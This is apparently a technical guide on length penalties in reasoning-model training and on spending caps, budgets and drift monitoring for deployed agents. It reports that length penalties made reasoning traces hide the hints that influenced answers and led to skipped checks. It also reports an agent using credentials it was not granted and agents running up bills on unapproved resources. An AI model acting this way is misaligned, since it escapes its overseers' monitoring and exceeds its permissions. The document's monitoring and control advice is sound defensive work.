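Here L is the length in tokens and γ is the penalty per token. If γ is 0.0001, a right answer of 1,000 tokens gets a reward of 0.9 and one of 5,000 tokens gets 0.5, so the longer right answer still gets more reward than a wrong one.

Peng, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Think Dense, Not Long*, argue that a fixed penalty is too harsh on hard problems and too lenient on easy ones. Their own test of a linear penalty doesn't fit this claim well. When they trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models with it, accuracy fell most on GSM8K, the easiest benchmark. One model's answers shrank from 1,683 tokens to 421, and its accuracy fell from 81.2% to 76.1%. The other's shrank from 1,700 tokens to 224, and its accuracy fell from 86.9% to 77.2%. On the far harder AIME 2025,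 the first model's accuracy rose by 1.4 points and the second's fell by 3.6. Accuracy may have dropped more on the easy problems because of how training compares the answers within a group.

### How the other answers change the penalty

GRPO scores each answer against the average of its group. Suppose a right answer earns 1 minus a penalty, γ, of 0.0001 per token, and a wrong answer earns 0. If a group contains right answers of 1,000 and 3,000 tokens and two wrong ones, the rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0 and 0, which average 0.4. The 3,000-token answer is 0.3 above the average, so training makes it more likely.

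Now suppose all four answers are right, with lengths of 500, 1,000, 3,000 and 5,000 tokens. The average reward is about 0.76. The 3,000-token answer gets 0.06 less than that, so training makes the same answer less likely.

Standard GRPO then divides these differences by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the group of four correct answers, the standard deviation is only 0.18, so the 5,000-token answer gets an advantage of about −1.5. A wrong answer in the mixed group gets about −1.0. Training can therefore penalise a long correct answer more than a wrong one.

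A smaller γ doesn't solve this. Making γ ten times smaller would shrink both the differences between the four right answers and the standard deviation tenfold, so the advantages would stay the same. As a model improves, more of its groups are entirely right, and in those groups a tiny penalty affects the advantages as much as a large one. Dr. GRPO doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so a smaller γ does weaken its penalty.

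The same thing happens in groups where every answer is wrong, if the developer penalises wrong answers for their length. Training then pushes the model at full strength towards shorter wrong answers, on the problems where it may need to reason for longer. *Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that this often ends in collapse, with length and accuracy both falling sharply. The study trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with eleven rewards. All eight runs with a continuous length term on wrong answers collapsed, as did one of the six others. In one collapsed run, the reward for every answer was reduced by up to 0.3 in proportion to its length. Accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 88.8% to 68.0%, and length fell from 5,553 tokens to 561.

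The difficulty is that a trivial difference in length produces as large an update as a big one, because advantages are divided by the standard deviation. With two answers, they are always 1 and −1. Lee and colleagues mistakenly explain the collapse by saying that advantages grow without limit as the lengths in a group converge, when the division keeps them bounded.

Their closest comparison is also weaker evidence than the overall count. All three runs that added a small length term for wrong answers collapsed, but so did one of the two runs without it, along almost the same path as the run with the smallest term. As printed, the formula for the three runs also gives longer wrong answers a higher reward instead of penalising them, though the explanation still stands if this is only a misprint.

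In *Think Twice*, Vollmer (2026) worked out when a length penalty causes training to discourage right answers. A right answer earned 1 if it was no longer than the median right answer in its group and 0.5 if it was longer. If 8 of 16 answers are right, the average reward is 0.375, so a long right answer still earns more than average. If 12 are right, the average rises to 0.5625 and a long right answer earns less than average. The change happens when two-thirds of the group is right.

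Vollmer saw a decline that fits this calculation while training a 10-billion-parameter model on maths and science. Between steps 40 and 78, the model's pass rate rose, but on GPQA-Diamond its median answer shrank from 1,122 tokens to 676 and its accuracy fell from 43.9% to 34.3%. Before this training, the model had scored 52.0% with answers twelve times as long as at step 40, so Vollmer goes too far in concluding that short reasoning was never the problem.

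The proposed fix is to set any negative advantage on a correct answer to zero. Three other specialist models were trained with this rule, but Vollmer did not use it to retrain the model whose performance had declined. The fix also leaves some pressure against long correct answers, because making short correct answers more likely takes probability away from other answers, including long correct ones.

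### Scoring accuracy and length separately

Peng and colleagues' remedy, published in February 2026, calculates one advantage for accuracy and another for length, then combines them:

advantage = accuracy advantage − β × length advantage

The accuracy advantage compares an answer's score of 1 or 0 with the average score of the other answers in its group. The length advantage compares a right answer only with other right answers, and is zero for wrong ones. It uses a length score between 0 and 1, so one extremely long answer can't dominate the comparison. The method multiplies the length advantage by the share of answers in the group that are right, which weakens the pressure to be brief on hard problems.

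Here are the two example groups again, with β set to 0.2, the lowest value Peng and colleagues tested. The linear penalty's figures are from before division by the standard deviation, a step the decoupled method omits.

| Group | Answer | Linear penalty | Decoupled |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two right, two wrong | Right, 1,000 tokens | +0.50 | +0.71 |
| | Right, 3,000 tokens | +0.30 | +0.62 |
| | Each wrong answer | −0.40 | −0.67 |
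| All right | 500 tokens | +0.19 | +0.06 |
| | 1,000 tokens | +0.14 | +0.05 |
| | 3,000 tokens | −0.06 | −0.02 |
| | 5,000 tokens | −0.26 | −0.09 |

The decoupled method still discourages the 3,000-token answer when all four answers are correct. But it discourages the correct 5,000-token answer about an eighth as strongly as a wrong one, compared with about two-thirds as strongly under the linear penalty.

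Peng and colleagues say that, under a linear penalty, wrong answers make training punish right answers too much for their length, but also that they weaken the pressure to be brief. The example supports only the second claim. Wrong answers lower the group's average reward, which raises the advantages of the short and long right answers equally and leaves the gap between them unchanged. They also widen the spread of rewards, so dividing by the standard deviation shrinks that gap.

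Removing the separate comparison among right answers from the method raised average length on MATH-500 from 3,248 to 3,973 tokens, with similar accuracy. Removing the adjustment for difficulty lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 26.5% to 21.9%. That is a difference of only about one and a half problems out of 30, though each model tried every problem 16 times.

### Relative lengths and budgets

Instead of charging a fixed price per token, a developer can compare an answer's length with others for the same question. Arora and Zanette did this in 2025. According to Paper Notes' *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, their reward for a right answer is

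1 − α·σ(relative length)

where σ squeezes the relative length into a number between 0 and 1. With α at 0.2, a right answer of average length earns 0.90, one that is two standard deviations longer earns 0.82, and no right answer can earn less than 0.80. After 100 training steps, 7-billion-parameter models used half as many tokens and lost less than 5% of their accuracy. This was a good result for 2025, but newer methods have matched the saving with smaller losses. When Peng and colleagues ran the method on their two small models, it saved only 6% of tokens on one and 24% on the other.

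*ERR+* (2026) compares each answer's length with the average for all answers in its group, right and wrong. Hard questions usually produce long answers, so the average is a rough measure of difficulty. A right answer gains reward for being shorter than average and loses it for being longer. A wrong answer can only lose reward, so a quick wrong guess earns no bonus. However, wrong answers still receive a continuous length penalty, as they did in all eight of Lee and colleagues' runs that collapsed with a length penalty.

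Aggarwal and Welleck's L1, another 2025 method, trains a model to reason to a length given in the prompt. This lets one model serve users with different budgets, but the user has to guess how much reasoning a question needs. Choosing an effort setting on current commercial models requires a similar guess.

A budget can also change during training. Zhai and colleagues suggest a token budget that rises with difficulty. Vollmer used one cap for all questions and lowered it by 4,096 tokens whenever it was cutting off fewer than 1% of right answers overall and fewer than 2% of right answers to hard questions. The cap fell from 49,152 tokens to 20,480. A rule like this protects long answers that are already right, but not longer reasoning that the model hasn't yet learned to finish.

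The best length also depends on how people will use the answers. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* found that accuracy peaked at an intermediate length in maths and coding, across several ways of controlling length. But the model's most common answer kept improving as outputs grew longer. Someone who samples many answers and takes the most common one may therefore want a weaker length penalty than someone who asks once.

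### Waiting until the model is accurate

Some methods penalise length only on problems the model can solve reliably. Li, Duo and colleagues (2026) also require that the model has already produced a shorter solution. Average length fell by 20–40%, and accuracy was similar or higher. In the six-success example, this rule would not penalise long attempts until the reasoner could solve the problem reliably.

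Lee and colleagues' method, ACOER, adjusts the penalty for the whole training run. It gives right answers a small bonus for brevity and raises the bonus by 2% at a time while accuracy holds. If accuracy drops by more than two points over 100 steps, it cuts the bonus by 5% at a time. The target length is 85% of the recent average length of right answers, but never below a fixed minimum. Until the target reaches that minimum, it stays below the current average, so the method relies on the accuracy check to keep answers from becoming too short.

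*LEASH*, by Li, Ma and colleagues, also adjusts the penalty during training, treating length control as a constrained optimisation problem. They argue that fixed penalties are hard to tune and can't adapt as a model's abilities change.

### Editing the training traces

All of these penalties act on a whole answer, although the waste may come only at the end. GRPO reinforces every token in a right answer equally, including any pointless checking after the solution. Wei, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models*, found that right attempts at a question repeated their answer more often than wrong attempts at the same question, so training could reinforce the repetition along with the solution.

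Their method edits the traces during training:

1. Find the first sentence by which a checking program can extract the right answer.
2. From there, look for the earliest point at which the model can stop and state that answer cleanly.
3. Cut the rest of the reasoning and have the model write a new final reply.
4. Keep the edit only if the new reply is right.
5. Score the edited version 1, an unedited right answer 0 and a wrong answer −1.

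The original and edited traces begin with the same reasoning. The method excludes this shared part when it trains the model to make the original trace less likely, so training doesn't discourage the steps that led to the answer.

Wei and colleagues also tested a length penalty, but average thinking was only 2–6% shorter than in the starting models, and on two of the three models it was longer than after ordinary GRPO. Other penalties have achieved much larger reductions, so this comparison doesn't show that editing beats a well-tuned penalty.

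*Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* estimates how much each step raises the model's probability of the right answer and puts most of the penalty on steps that contribute little. Reasoning shrank by 64.3% on average and accuracy rose by 5.7%. *Correct concise and complete multistage training for adaptive reasoning* takes a simpler approach, first training the model on its shortest correct answer to each problem and then adding a length penalty.

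### How much the penalty itself saves

Papers usually measure savings by comparing the finished model with the starting one. Some of the change can come from the extra training itself, so a fairer comparison uses a model that had the same training without the penalty.

| Method and starting model | Before training | Ordinary training | With the method | Tokens saved compared with ordinary training |
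| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ACOER, Qwen3-1.7B | 5,553 tokens, 88.8% | 4,091 tokens, 88.8% | 2,134 tokens, 88.4% | 48% |
| Decoupled advantage, R1-Distill-1.5B | 6,612 tokens, 65.0% | 6,061 tokens, 68.1% | 4,908 tokens, 68.5% | 19% |
| Decoupled advantage, DeepScaleR-1.5B | 4,522 tokens, 72.5% | 4,182 tokens, 72.5% | 3,095 tokens, 72.2% | 26% |
| Trace editing, Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 17,407 tokens, 71.8% | 16,739 tokens, 71.5% | 12,545 tokens, 72.3% | 25% |
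| Trace editing, Qwen3-30B-Thinking | 14,572 tokens, 80.8% | 13,238 tokens, 78.7% | 10,979 tokens, 79.8% | 17% |

The rows come from different benchmarks, so we can't use them to rank the methods. They show that removing a lot of reasoning doesn't have to lower average accuracy. Ordinary training shortened the answers in every row, by 4–26%, although its reward did not penalise length. ACOER's headline reduction of 62% therefore includes some shortening that ordinary training would also have produced.

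Most of this evidence comes from small open models and maths tasks. Trace editing also transferred only partly to programming problems, which were not in the training data. Across the three models Wei and colleagues tested, it saved 8–17% of thinking tokens on those problems, compared with 22–32% on competition maths.

### Penalties on tool calls

Training that rewards only the final answer can also teach an agent to make needless calls. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* (2026) found that such training raised the number of tool-calling turns in Qwen2.5-7B from 2.2 to 6.8. But *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026) studied models that use tools to inspect images, and found that ordinary training drove their tool use towards zero while accuracy rose. A developer should therefore check whether tool use is rising or falling before adding a penalty.

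The same study describes a penalty with a free allowance. If the agent makes n calls and the allowance is N, the term added to the reward is

min(N − n, 0)

With an allowance of three, three calls incur no penalty and five calls incur a penalty of 2. This discourages long loops without penalising ordinary use, but it does not discourage pointless calls within the allowance. The study also tested a bonus for using tools. Calls rose rapidly, but accuracy rose only slightly, to 59.9%.

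*Spurious Tool Use* (2026) penalises only unnecessary tool calls. A small model, GPT-5 Nano, is given the question and the call and judges whether a competent model could have answered without the tool. Each unnecessary call carries a penalty weighted at 0.5, so if these penalties add up, two such calls cancel the reward for a right answer. The model in training may also be weaker than the competent model used as the standard, and may need a calculator for arithmetic that the competent model could do without one.

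In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) compare tool use with what the model can do on its own. They include attempts without tools in each training group and penalise redundant calls mainly on easier questions. Compared with GRPO, their method cut tool calls by 18–25% across three models and improved average performance by 7–10%. They warn that a uniform penalty or a hard limit can also suppress useful exploration.

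A developer who mainly cares about cost should penalise both the number of calls and the amount of text they return. Otherwise the agent could make fewer calls by requesting much more text in each one.

### Correcting preference training

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of preferred and rejected answers without a separate reward model, but it can still exaggerate a slight preference for length. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (Park, Ermon and colleagues, 2024) used dialogue data in which preferred answers averaged 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7. The trained model's answers were about twice as long.

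For each pair, DPO calculates a margin m, which measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred answer and away from the rejected one. It minimises −log σ(m), where σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. Park and colleagues took α off the reward for each token and worked through the same derivation, which gives

loss = −log σ(m + α × (preferred length − rejected length))

If the preferred answer is longer, the extra term makes the loss smaller, so the model learns less from that pair. When α is 0.01 and the answers differ by 50 tokens, a pair in which the shorter answer is preferred has about 1.65 times as much influence at the start of training as one in which the longer answer is preferred.

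With this correction, answers stayed much closer to their original length. The corrected models won close to 20% more often on dialogue and 15% more often on summaries than uncorrected models that wrote equally long answers. The uncorrected models had reached that length through a stronger penalty on any change from the starting model, which also held back useful changes.

When there is a separate reward model, a developer can estimate how much its scores rise with answer length and subtract that amount. Zhao and colleagues' version of this correction produced shorter answers that won comparisons more often. But an estimate fitted across all questions can be wrong for any one of them. Lamparth and colleagues tested one such correction on maths problems by having five reward models choose the best of several answers. For all five models, the corrected scores tended to be higher for longer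 answers to the same problem, and for four of them this tendency was stronger than before the correction. In one case, the chosen answers became 3.6 points less accurate.

Fein and colleagues instead change the reward model's internal activations. They show the model concise and wordy versions of the same correct solutions, average the activations for each kind, and take the difference between the averages as the direction that represents length. They then set each new answer's component along that direction to zero before the model scores the answer.

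This approach doesn't require knowing how reward varies with length, and it can correct a bias towards either long or short answers. It reduced the bias in both kinds of reward model without lowering accuracy on the concise solutions. When Lamparth and colleagues later used the corrected models to select answers, results improved for four of the five and got worse for the fifth.

### When correcting one bias strengthens another

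In May 2026, Lamparth and colleagues reported that a length penalty can make a model more confident and less accurate. They trained Llama-3.2-3B with a modern reward model, subtracting 0, 4 or 8 points per 100 tokens, and ran each version four times.

| Measure | No penalty | Largest penalty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average answer length | 204 tokens | 170 tokens |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, with free-form answers | 56% | 41% |
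| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones (0.5 is chance) | 0.72 | 0.65 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a developer who checked only those would have concluded that the correction worked. The runs without a penalty kept the starting model's confidence and accuracy, which means the penalty caused the damage.

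Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. A reward model may give higher scores to both long answers and confident ones. Once training penalises length, sounding confident is an easier way to earn reward, and dropping a hedge also saves tokens. The experiment is good evidence of the harm but weaker evidence for this explanation. Shorter answers may also leave less room to recall a fact or express doubt, which could lower accuracy and raise confidence even if the reward model did not favour confidence. Repeating the training with a reward model corrected for its bias against expressions of doubt would help to separate the two explanations.

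They also proved that no score on a fixed collection of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, because the outcome depends on what the language model learns to write after the correction, and those answers aren't in the collection. None of the 30 published corrections they surveyed came with enough evidence to tell which had happened. They recommend training on the corrected reward, or using it to select new answers, with at least two different starting models, and then measuring accuracy, confidence and flattery as well as length.

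### Hard problems and skipped checks

Average accuracy can stay stable while accuracy on hard problems falls. ACOER's overall accuracy on MATH-500 was within half a point of the starting model's, but its accuracy on the hardest level fell from 78.4% to 74.6%, while most easier levels improved slightly. Peng and colleagues found that strengthening their penalty lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 from 24.9% to 23.1%, although a moderate penalty helped on MATH-500. These differences amount to a few problems at most, but they are in the direction expected from penalising each attempt.

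Brevity can also spread from tasks that don't need reasoning to tasks that do. In an earlier stage of Vollmer's training, three-quarters of the questions involved formatting or tool calls, which a short checklist could solve, and none involved science. Instruction-following improved by 13 points, but answers to graduate-level science questions became about a fifth as long and their accuracy fell from 52.0% to 43.4%. Accuracy on competition maths fell from 60% to 40%. Vollmer's planned fix is a more balanced set of questions, so that training penalises the model when it gets science wrong by answering too briefly.

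Some of the reasoning that a length penalty removes may be useful checking. *Side effects of length penalty in RL* describes training Qwen3-4B on maths with a penalty for long correct answers. The model took more shortcuts, showed more signs of laziness, and refused more requests involving fraud or deception. The study found no critically bad side effects. However, skipping a check doesn't lower a maths reward if the answer happens to be right, so developers should also test the model on tasks where an unchecked mistake has consequences.

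### Reasoning that people can monitor

A reasoning trace can also help people see why a model gave an answer. One way to test this is to add a hint to a question, such as a remark pointing to a particular option, and look at cases where it changes the model's answer. If the trace never mentions the hint, a reader can't tell from it that the hint influenced the model.

NeuronFeed's *Length penalties in AI reasoning models reduce transparency* reports that models trained with length penalties kept most of their accuracy on multiple-choice questions but mentioned the hints they were given far less often. Some drop is inevitable, because a shorter trace has fewer sentences in which a hint could appear. To account for this, the researchers deleted random sentences from full-length traces until they were as short as the compressed ones. The randomly shortened traces still mentioned the hints much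 more often than the compressed ones, and the pattern held on five sets of questions.

So the penalty had removed mentions of the hint more readily than other text. That makes sense if the model can use a hint without writing about it, since the mention then uses tokens without increasing the reward. The redundancy ratio would count such a sentence as waste, because the model reaches the same answer without it. A developer who relies on traces for monitoring should run the hint test before and after adding a penalty, and accept a longer trace if the shorter one no longer shows what influenced the answer.

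## Setting limits and watching for drift in deployment

A length penalty changes how much a model tends to use, but it can't guarantee that any particular run will stop. An operator needs limits enforced by software outside the model to guarantee that.

### Caps, alerts and automatic top-ups

Billing pages often show these three settings side by side, though only the first stops any spending.

| Setting | What happens at the chosen amount |
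| --- | --- |
| Hard cap | Requests fail or work pauses until someone raises the limit or a new billing period begins |
| Alert | Someone gets a message, and work continues |
| Automatic top-up | The provider charges the customer for more credit, and work continues |

Entering a spending limit doesn't always cap spending. OpenAI's *Spend limits* describes a monthly limit that makes requests fail only if the customer also turns on enforcement. In the forum thread *How to Set Billing Limits and Restrict Model Usage for a Project*, a user quotes an older notice describing a monthly budget that only sent alerts.

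Prepaid credit works as a cap only if automatic top-up is off. According to Anthropic's *Manage usage credits for paid Claude plans*, extra usage continues until the customer reaches a monthly spending limit or runs out of credit with top-up off. If an account is set to buy another $50 of credit whenever its balance falls below $10, a looping agent can keep spending until it reaches the monthly limit, which customers can set to "unlimited".

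### Five controls, in the order to set them

| Control | Stops | Misses | Cost in unfinished work |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hard cap on the account | A runaway bill for the services it covers | Waste below the cap, and spending through other accounts | Every job on the account fails, including normal ones |
| Budget per task, shared with child agents | One job using up the whole account's allowance | Many jobs that each stay within budget | The job pauses or ends partway |
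| Limit on turns and identical calls | Simple loops | A few very large turns, and loops whose calls vary | Long jobs, and jobs that are waiting for something |
| Approval for new paid resources | Servers and services nobody asked for | Overuse of resources already approved | The job waits for an answer |
| Alerts | Nothing by themselves | Anything that happens before a person reacts | None |

### The account cap

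OpenAI lets customers cap usage for a whole organisation or a single project. Separate caps for testing and production keep a runaway test from shutting down a live service.

Spending caps take effect after a delay, which Google's *Giving you more transparency and control over your Gemini API costs* puts at about ten minutes for its project caps. The customer pays for any spending over the cap in the meantime. The accounting agent that ran up $50,000 in under an hour was spending more than $800 a minute, so a ten-minute delay at that rate would let through over $8,000.

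A spending cap may also leave some charges uncapped. According to Google Cloud's *Manage spend cap budgets*, each cap applies to one service in one project, and only four services are eligible. Storage and rented servers that are already running keep adding charges, so the cap would not stop the charges for five oversized machines that an agent had already rented. If someone lifts a cap so an urgent job can continue, it won't trigger again that month unless they also raise the amount.

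Google also sets its own caps. Its *Billing* lists a cap of $250 for new paying accounts, rising to $100,000 or more with payment history. An operator who relies on these caps will have less protection as the account grows.

A spending cap is worth testing before you rely on it. In the forum thread *Per project and per organization spending limits buttons missing*, an OpenAI customer reported that a project had spent $1,800 against a $1,000 cap. This is one person's account, but you can test a cap cheaply by setting one of a few dollars on a spare project, sending requests until they fail, and checking the bill.

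### A budget for each task

A task budget should cover every agent that the first agent starts. *Budget*, part of the software company Docker's documentation for its agent harness, explains that if each agent had its own $5 allowance, an agent and the 20 others it started could spend $105 in total. Docker therefore makes all the agents in a run share one budget, which can limit money, tokens or working time.

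Anthropic's *Session budgets* describes a similar dollar cap for agents that run on its platform. The cap counts tokens, web searches and running time at list price, so a customer with a discount reaches it before spending that much. The session then pauses with its history and files intact, whereas Docker ends the run. Raising the cap resumes the work.

Both systems let a request in progress finish, so spending can exceed the cap. Claude Code can evidently exceed its budget too. In *When the Docs Fall Short*, LinuxJedi gave it a one-cent budget for a 2,000-word essay, and it spent about eight cents. The overshoot can be much larger with many agents. If 20 agents in an Anthropic session are each partway through a $2 request when the session reaches its cap, the session could overshoot by almost $40.

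Repeated jobs need another limit, because each scheduled run on Anthropic's platform gets a new budget. A job with a $20 budget that runs 100 times a day can spend $2,000 a day. Docker's counters also reset when the software restarts, and its dollar limit doesn't cover models for which it has no price.

### Turns, repeated calls and approvals

A turn limit is easy to set, but the number of turns is a poor measure of token use. Ten turns that each read 400,000 tokens read eight times as many in total as 50 turns that each read 10,000. Limiting the length of each response doesn't limit the number of responses, and the malicious tool servers exploited this by making the model respond more times.

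To catch loops, the harness can compare each tool call with earlier ones and stop the agent after, say, five identical calls with identical results. It needs to compare results because an agent checking on a software build may repeat the same call while the build progresses from 40% to 60%. If the result is only "still running", the harness should make the agent wait longer between checks. This rule will not catch a loop if each call contains a new timestamp or slightly different filler, so the task budget is still necessary.

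*The OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*, guidance from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, recommends human approval for high-cost actions. Telling the agent to ask first is not enough, because it may ignore or misread the instruction. The agent's account should lack permission to create paid resources, and a separate system should create them after a person agrees. The approval should specify the number and size of the resources, their maximum price and an end date. An approval limited to one $10-a-month server would have prevented most of the network-scanning agent's $6,531 bill.

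Requiring approval doesn't help when an agent finds credentials that already work, as Claude Opus 5 did. It also leaves overnight jobs waiting until morning, and someone who gets dozens of requests a day may stop reading them. Allowing small purchases within the task budget without approval reduces the number of requests.

### Alerts

Google Cloud sends alerts at 50%, 80% and 100% of a cap. With a $3,000 monthly cap, a faulty job that starts on the first of the month and spends $100 an hour would run for 15 hours before the first alert. An alert for spending more than $25 in an hour would trigger after about 15 minutes, plus any reporting delay.

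Normal use is the best guide for setting alerts. Anthropic reports that Claude Code costs businesses an average of about $13 per developer per active day, and less than $30 for 90% of users. A daily alert at $30 would therefore flag about a tenth of users, many of whom may have more work to do.

### OWASP's entry on unbounded consumption

OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of software security risks, includes "unbounded consumption" in its list for language models. SC Media's *OWASP warns of ‘unbounded consumption’ risks in AI models* lists risks including denial of service, where a system becomes too busy to serve its users, and denial of wallet, where an attacker runs up the victim's bill. OWASP's *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption* also covers attackers who copy a model by training another on its outputs, which can happen even when no single request is wasteful.

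OWASP's first recommendation is to reject inputs above a reasonable size. That helps against floods of text but, as Gu and colleagues point out, not against short requests that cause heavy computation. The entry is also mainly about attackers, and no attacker was involved in the $50,000 bill. The Cloud Security Alliance's advice on the same risk is closer to what an operator of agents needs because it adds blocks on runaway agents, usage dashboards and real-time alerts.

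### Asking the model to use less

Caps interrupt work, so it helps if the model finishes before reaching them. The effort setting is the simplest way to encourage this. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code* explains that effort affects how many files the model reads, how much it checks, and how much it does before consulting the user. At low effort, the model is more likely to ask for missing information than to look for it. This saves tokens when someone is there to answer, but may leave an unattended job unfinished.

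An operator can also state a budget in the prompt. Anthropic's *Task budgets* describes an automated version, in beta for several Claude models, that gives the model a running count of the tokens it has left. The budget is "a soft hint, not a hard cap", and the model may exceed it to finish an action.

This count is a poor guide to the bill because it includes each piece of text only once, even though the model rereads earlier text on every turn. The earlier 50-turn session, which added 2,000 tokens per turn, would use 100,000 tokens of a task budget, but the model would read 2.55 million. An operator who wants to limit cost also needs a dollar cap.

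If the budget is clearly too small, the model may refuse the task, do only part of it or stop early. Anthropic recommends first measuring use without a budget, then starting with a budget at the 99th percentile, the amount that only one task in a hundred exceeds.

### Stopping the reasoning from outside

With an open model, the operator's software can stop the model's reasoning. In a confidence-based exit, the software checks after each step whether the model seems ready to answer. For example, it might have the model draft an answer and end the reasoning if the model assigns that answer a high enough probability.

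ThinkBrake, a 2026 method, works without a draft. It compares the probability of the marker that ends the reasoning with that of the most likely alternative, and ends the reasoning when the gap between their logarithms is below a threshold. If the alternative has a probability of 30% and the end marker 20%, the gap is ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.41, so a threshold of 0.5 would end the reasoning there. Raising the threshold saves more tokens but cuts off more useful checks, and no threshold can protect against a model that is confident and wrong.

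Another approach makes hesitation words less likely. Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, tested it on quantised models, which store their numbers less precisely to save memory. They subtracted a fixed amount from the scores of 50 tokens, such as "wait", "but" and "alternatively", before the model selected its next token.

Subtracting 1 from a token's logit multiplies its odds by about 0.37. If "wait" is the only penalised token likely to come next, a 30% probability falls to 14%, but a 99% probability falls only to 97%. This is much gentler than banning the words, which lowered Qwen3-32B's accuracy on a maths competition by 14 points.

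The penalty shortened reasoning traces by 12% to 23% on average, and average accuracy held steady or improved in most cases and fell slightly in a few. Penalising 50 random tokens made little difference. Penalising the tokens that quantisation affected least, mainly mathematical and formatting ones, made traces up to 41% longer and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5%. All five models date from 2025 or earlier, so an operator should test the list on the model they use.

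### How much better stopping could save

In October 2026, *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking* compared three approaches to stopping reasoning, using the answer key to find the best each could do. Full reasoning got 72.3% of answers right. The third column shows the smallest budget that could match that accuracy, as a share of the tokens full reasoning used.

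| Approach | What it chooses | Budget needed to match full reasoning | Highest accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Routing | Full reasoning or none, for each question | 71.4% | 73% |
| Fixed budget | A token limit for each question | 35.0% | 76% |
| Early exit | A stopping point for each trace | 14.2% | 81% |

The ranking was inevitable because a fixed budget can be zero or large enough for the full trace, which covers both of routing's choices, and early exit can reproduce any fixed budget. The size of the gaps is more useful, as it suggests that deciding how much to reason while the model is reasoning could save much more than deciding beforehand.

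Real methods don't have access to the correct answers, as the ideal ones did. The ideal methods could use no tokens on questions the model never gets right, and ideal early exit could also pick the best of many noisy scores on each trace, even if that score was high by chance. The study adapted one published method for each approach, including ThinkBrake for early exit, and all three fell short of the ideal. Its token counts also exclude the work of deciding when to stop. The 35% figure assumes a different limit for each question, so an operator who sets one limit for all questions should expect to save less.

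### Detecting drift between model versions

A new version of a model may give equally good answers and use more tokens. The following test looks for this directly:

1. Choose a fixed set of tasks that resemble real work and have checkable results.
2. Run both versions in the same harness at the same effort setting, alternating between them so that a temporary problem with the service affects both.
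3. Keep the tasks that both versions solve, and record each version's success rate on the full set.
4. For each remaining task, calculate ln(new tokens / old tokens), then average the results.

Without step 3, a version that gives up early would look efficient. The logarithm makes increases and decreases count equally. If one task goes from 1,000 tokens to 2,000 and another from 2,000 to 1,000, the plain ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, suggesting a 25% rise, while the log ratios average zero.

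The number of tasks depends on how much token use varies between runs of the same task. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.35 in log tokens. This is realistic for coding agents: in Bai and colleagues' study, the longest of four runs typically used twice as many tokens as the shortest, which implies a standard deviation of about 0.34 if log tokens roughly follow a bell curve. Both versions vary, so with n tasks the standard error of the average is

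0.35 × √2 / √n

A 10% rise is ln(1.1), or 0.095.

| Tasks that both versions solve | Standard error | 95% interval around a measured 10% rise | Chance of detecting a true 10% rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.049 | −0.2% to +21% | 49% |
| 400 | 0.025 | +5% to +15% | 97% |

A 10% rise is barely visible with 100 tasks but clear with 400. If both versions solve only 60% of the tasks, the full set needs about 670 to leave 400 that both solved. The formula assumes that the update affects every task equally. If the update lengthens some tasks and shortens others, the test needs more tasks, and repeating the same ones won't fully make up for having too few.

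An average of log ratios can hide a rare, very long run. If 100 tasks start at the same length and one of them then uses 100 times as many tokens while the rest don't change, the average implies a rise of about 5%, but the total nearly doubles. The operator should also compare total tokens and the longest runs. If the new version divides text into tokens differently, comparing the dollar cost will show whether the customer pays more.

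A model's behaviour may change while its name stays the same. When Lotfi and colleagues compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model to 3 bits per weight, its average trace on MATH-500 grew from 5,200 tokens to 23,400 and its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0%. A different 3-bit method gave average traces of 6,800 tokens and an accuracy of 71.6%, and milder compression changed little. Someone who hosts an open model should rerun the drift test after changing its precision, as well as after an update.

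### Hard tasks and slow growth

An alarm for high token use will often go off because the task is hard. In the October 2026 comparison of stopping methods, models averaged 3,678 thinking tokens on MATH-500 problems and 13,121 on AIME problems. An alarm set at twice the MATH-500 average would flag a typical AIME problem.

Separate thresholds for each kind of task help, though normal variation will still cause some false alarms. With the same standard deviation of 0.35, about 2.4% of normal runs use more than twice the median, and fewer than 0.1% use more than three times. At 10,000 runs a day, a threshold of twice the median would cause about 240 false alarms a day, and a threshold of three times the median would cause about 8. Real numbers will probably be higher, because tasks of the same kind also differ and extreme runs are more common than a bell curve predicts.

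One option is to send an alert when a run reaches twice the median usage and pause it at three times. A reviewer can check whether the agent is making progress, such as by passing more tests, before deciding whether to let it continue. Stopping every such run would most affect users with difficult problems.

Alarms can miss slow growth in token use. If use rises by 3% a month, an alarm that triggers when use is 10% higher than the previous month will never go off, but use will be 43% higher after a year. A threshold based on recent averages will rise along with use.

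The operator should therefore compare each month's results with a fixed baseline. With 400 tasks, one monthly rise of 3% is only 1.2 standard errors. After three such rises, the total is 9.3%, or 3.6 standard errors, which is hard to mistake for chance. The operator should also save the baseline's token counts, because the provider may withdraw the old model.

Tracking the number of runs and the cost per completed task in real use can reveal growth in what users ask for, even when every run stays within its budget. A fixed set of tasks won't show this growth.

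### Metering outside the agent's reach

All of these checks depend on an accurate count, which the agent should not be able to change or bypass. The operator can send every model request through a gateway, a separate server that holds the provider's keys, enforces the budget and keeps a log. The agent gets only a temporary credential for the gateway. Opus 5 had no such barrier in RSIGym.

The gateway can't count requests that never reach it, so the operator has to compare its log with other records.

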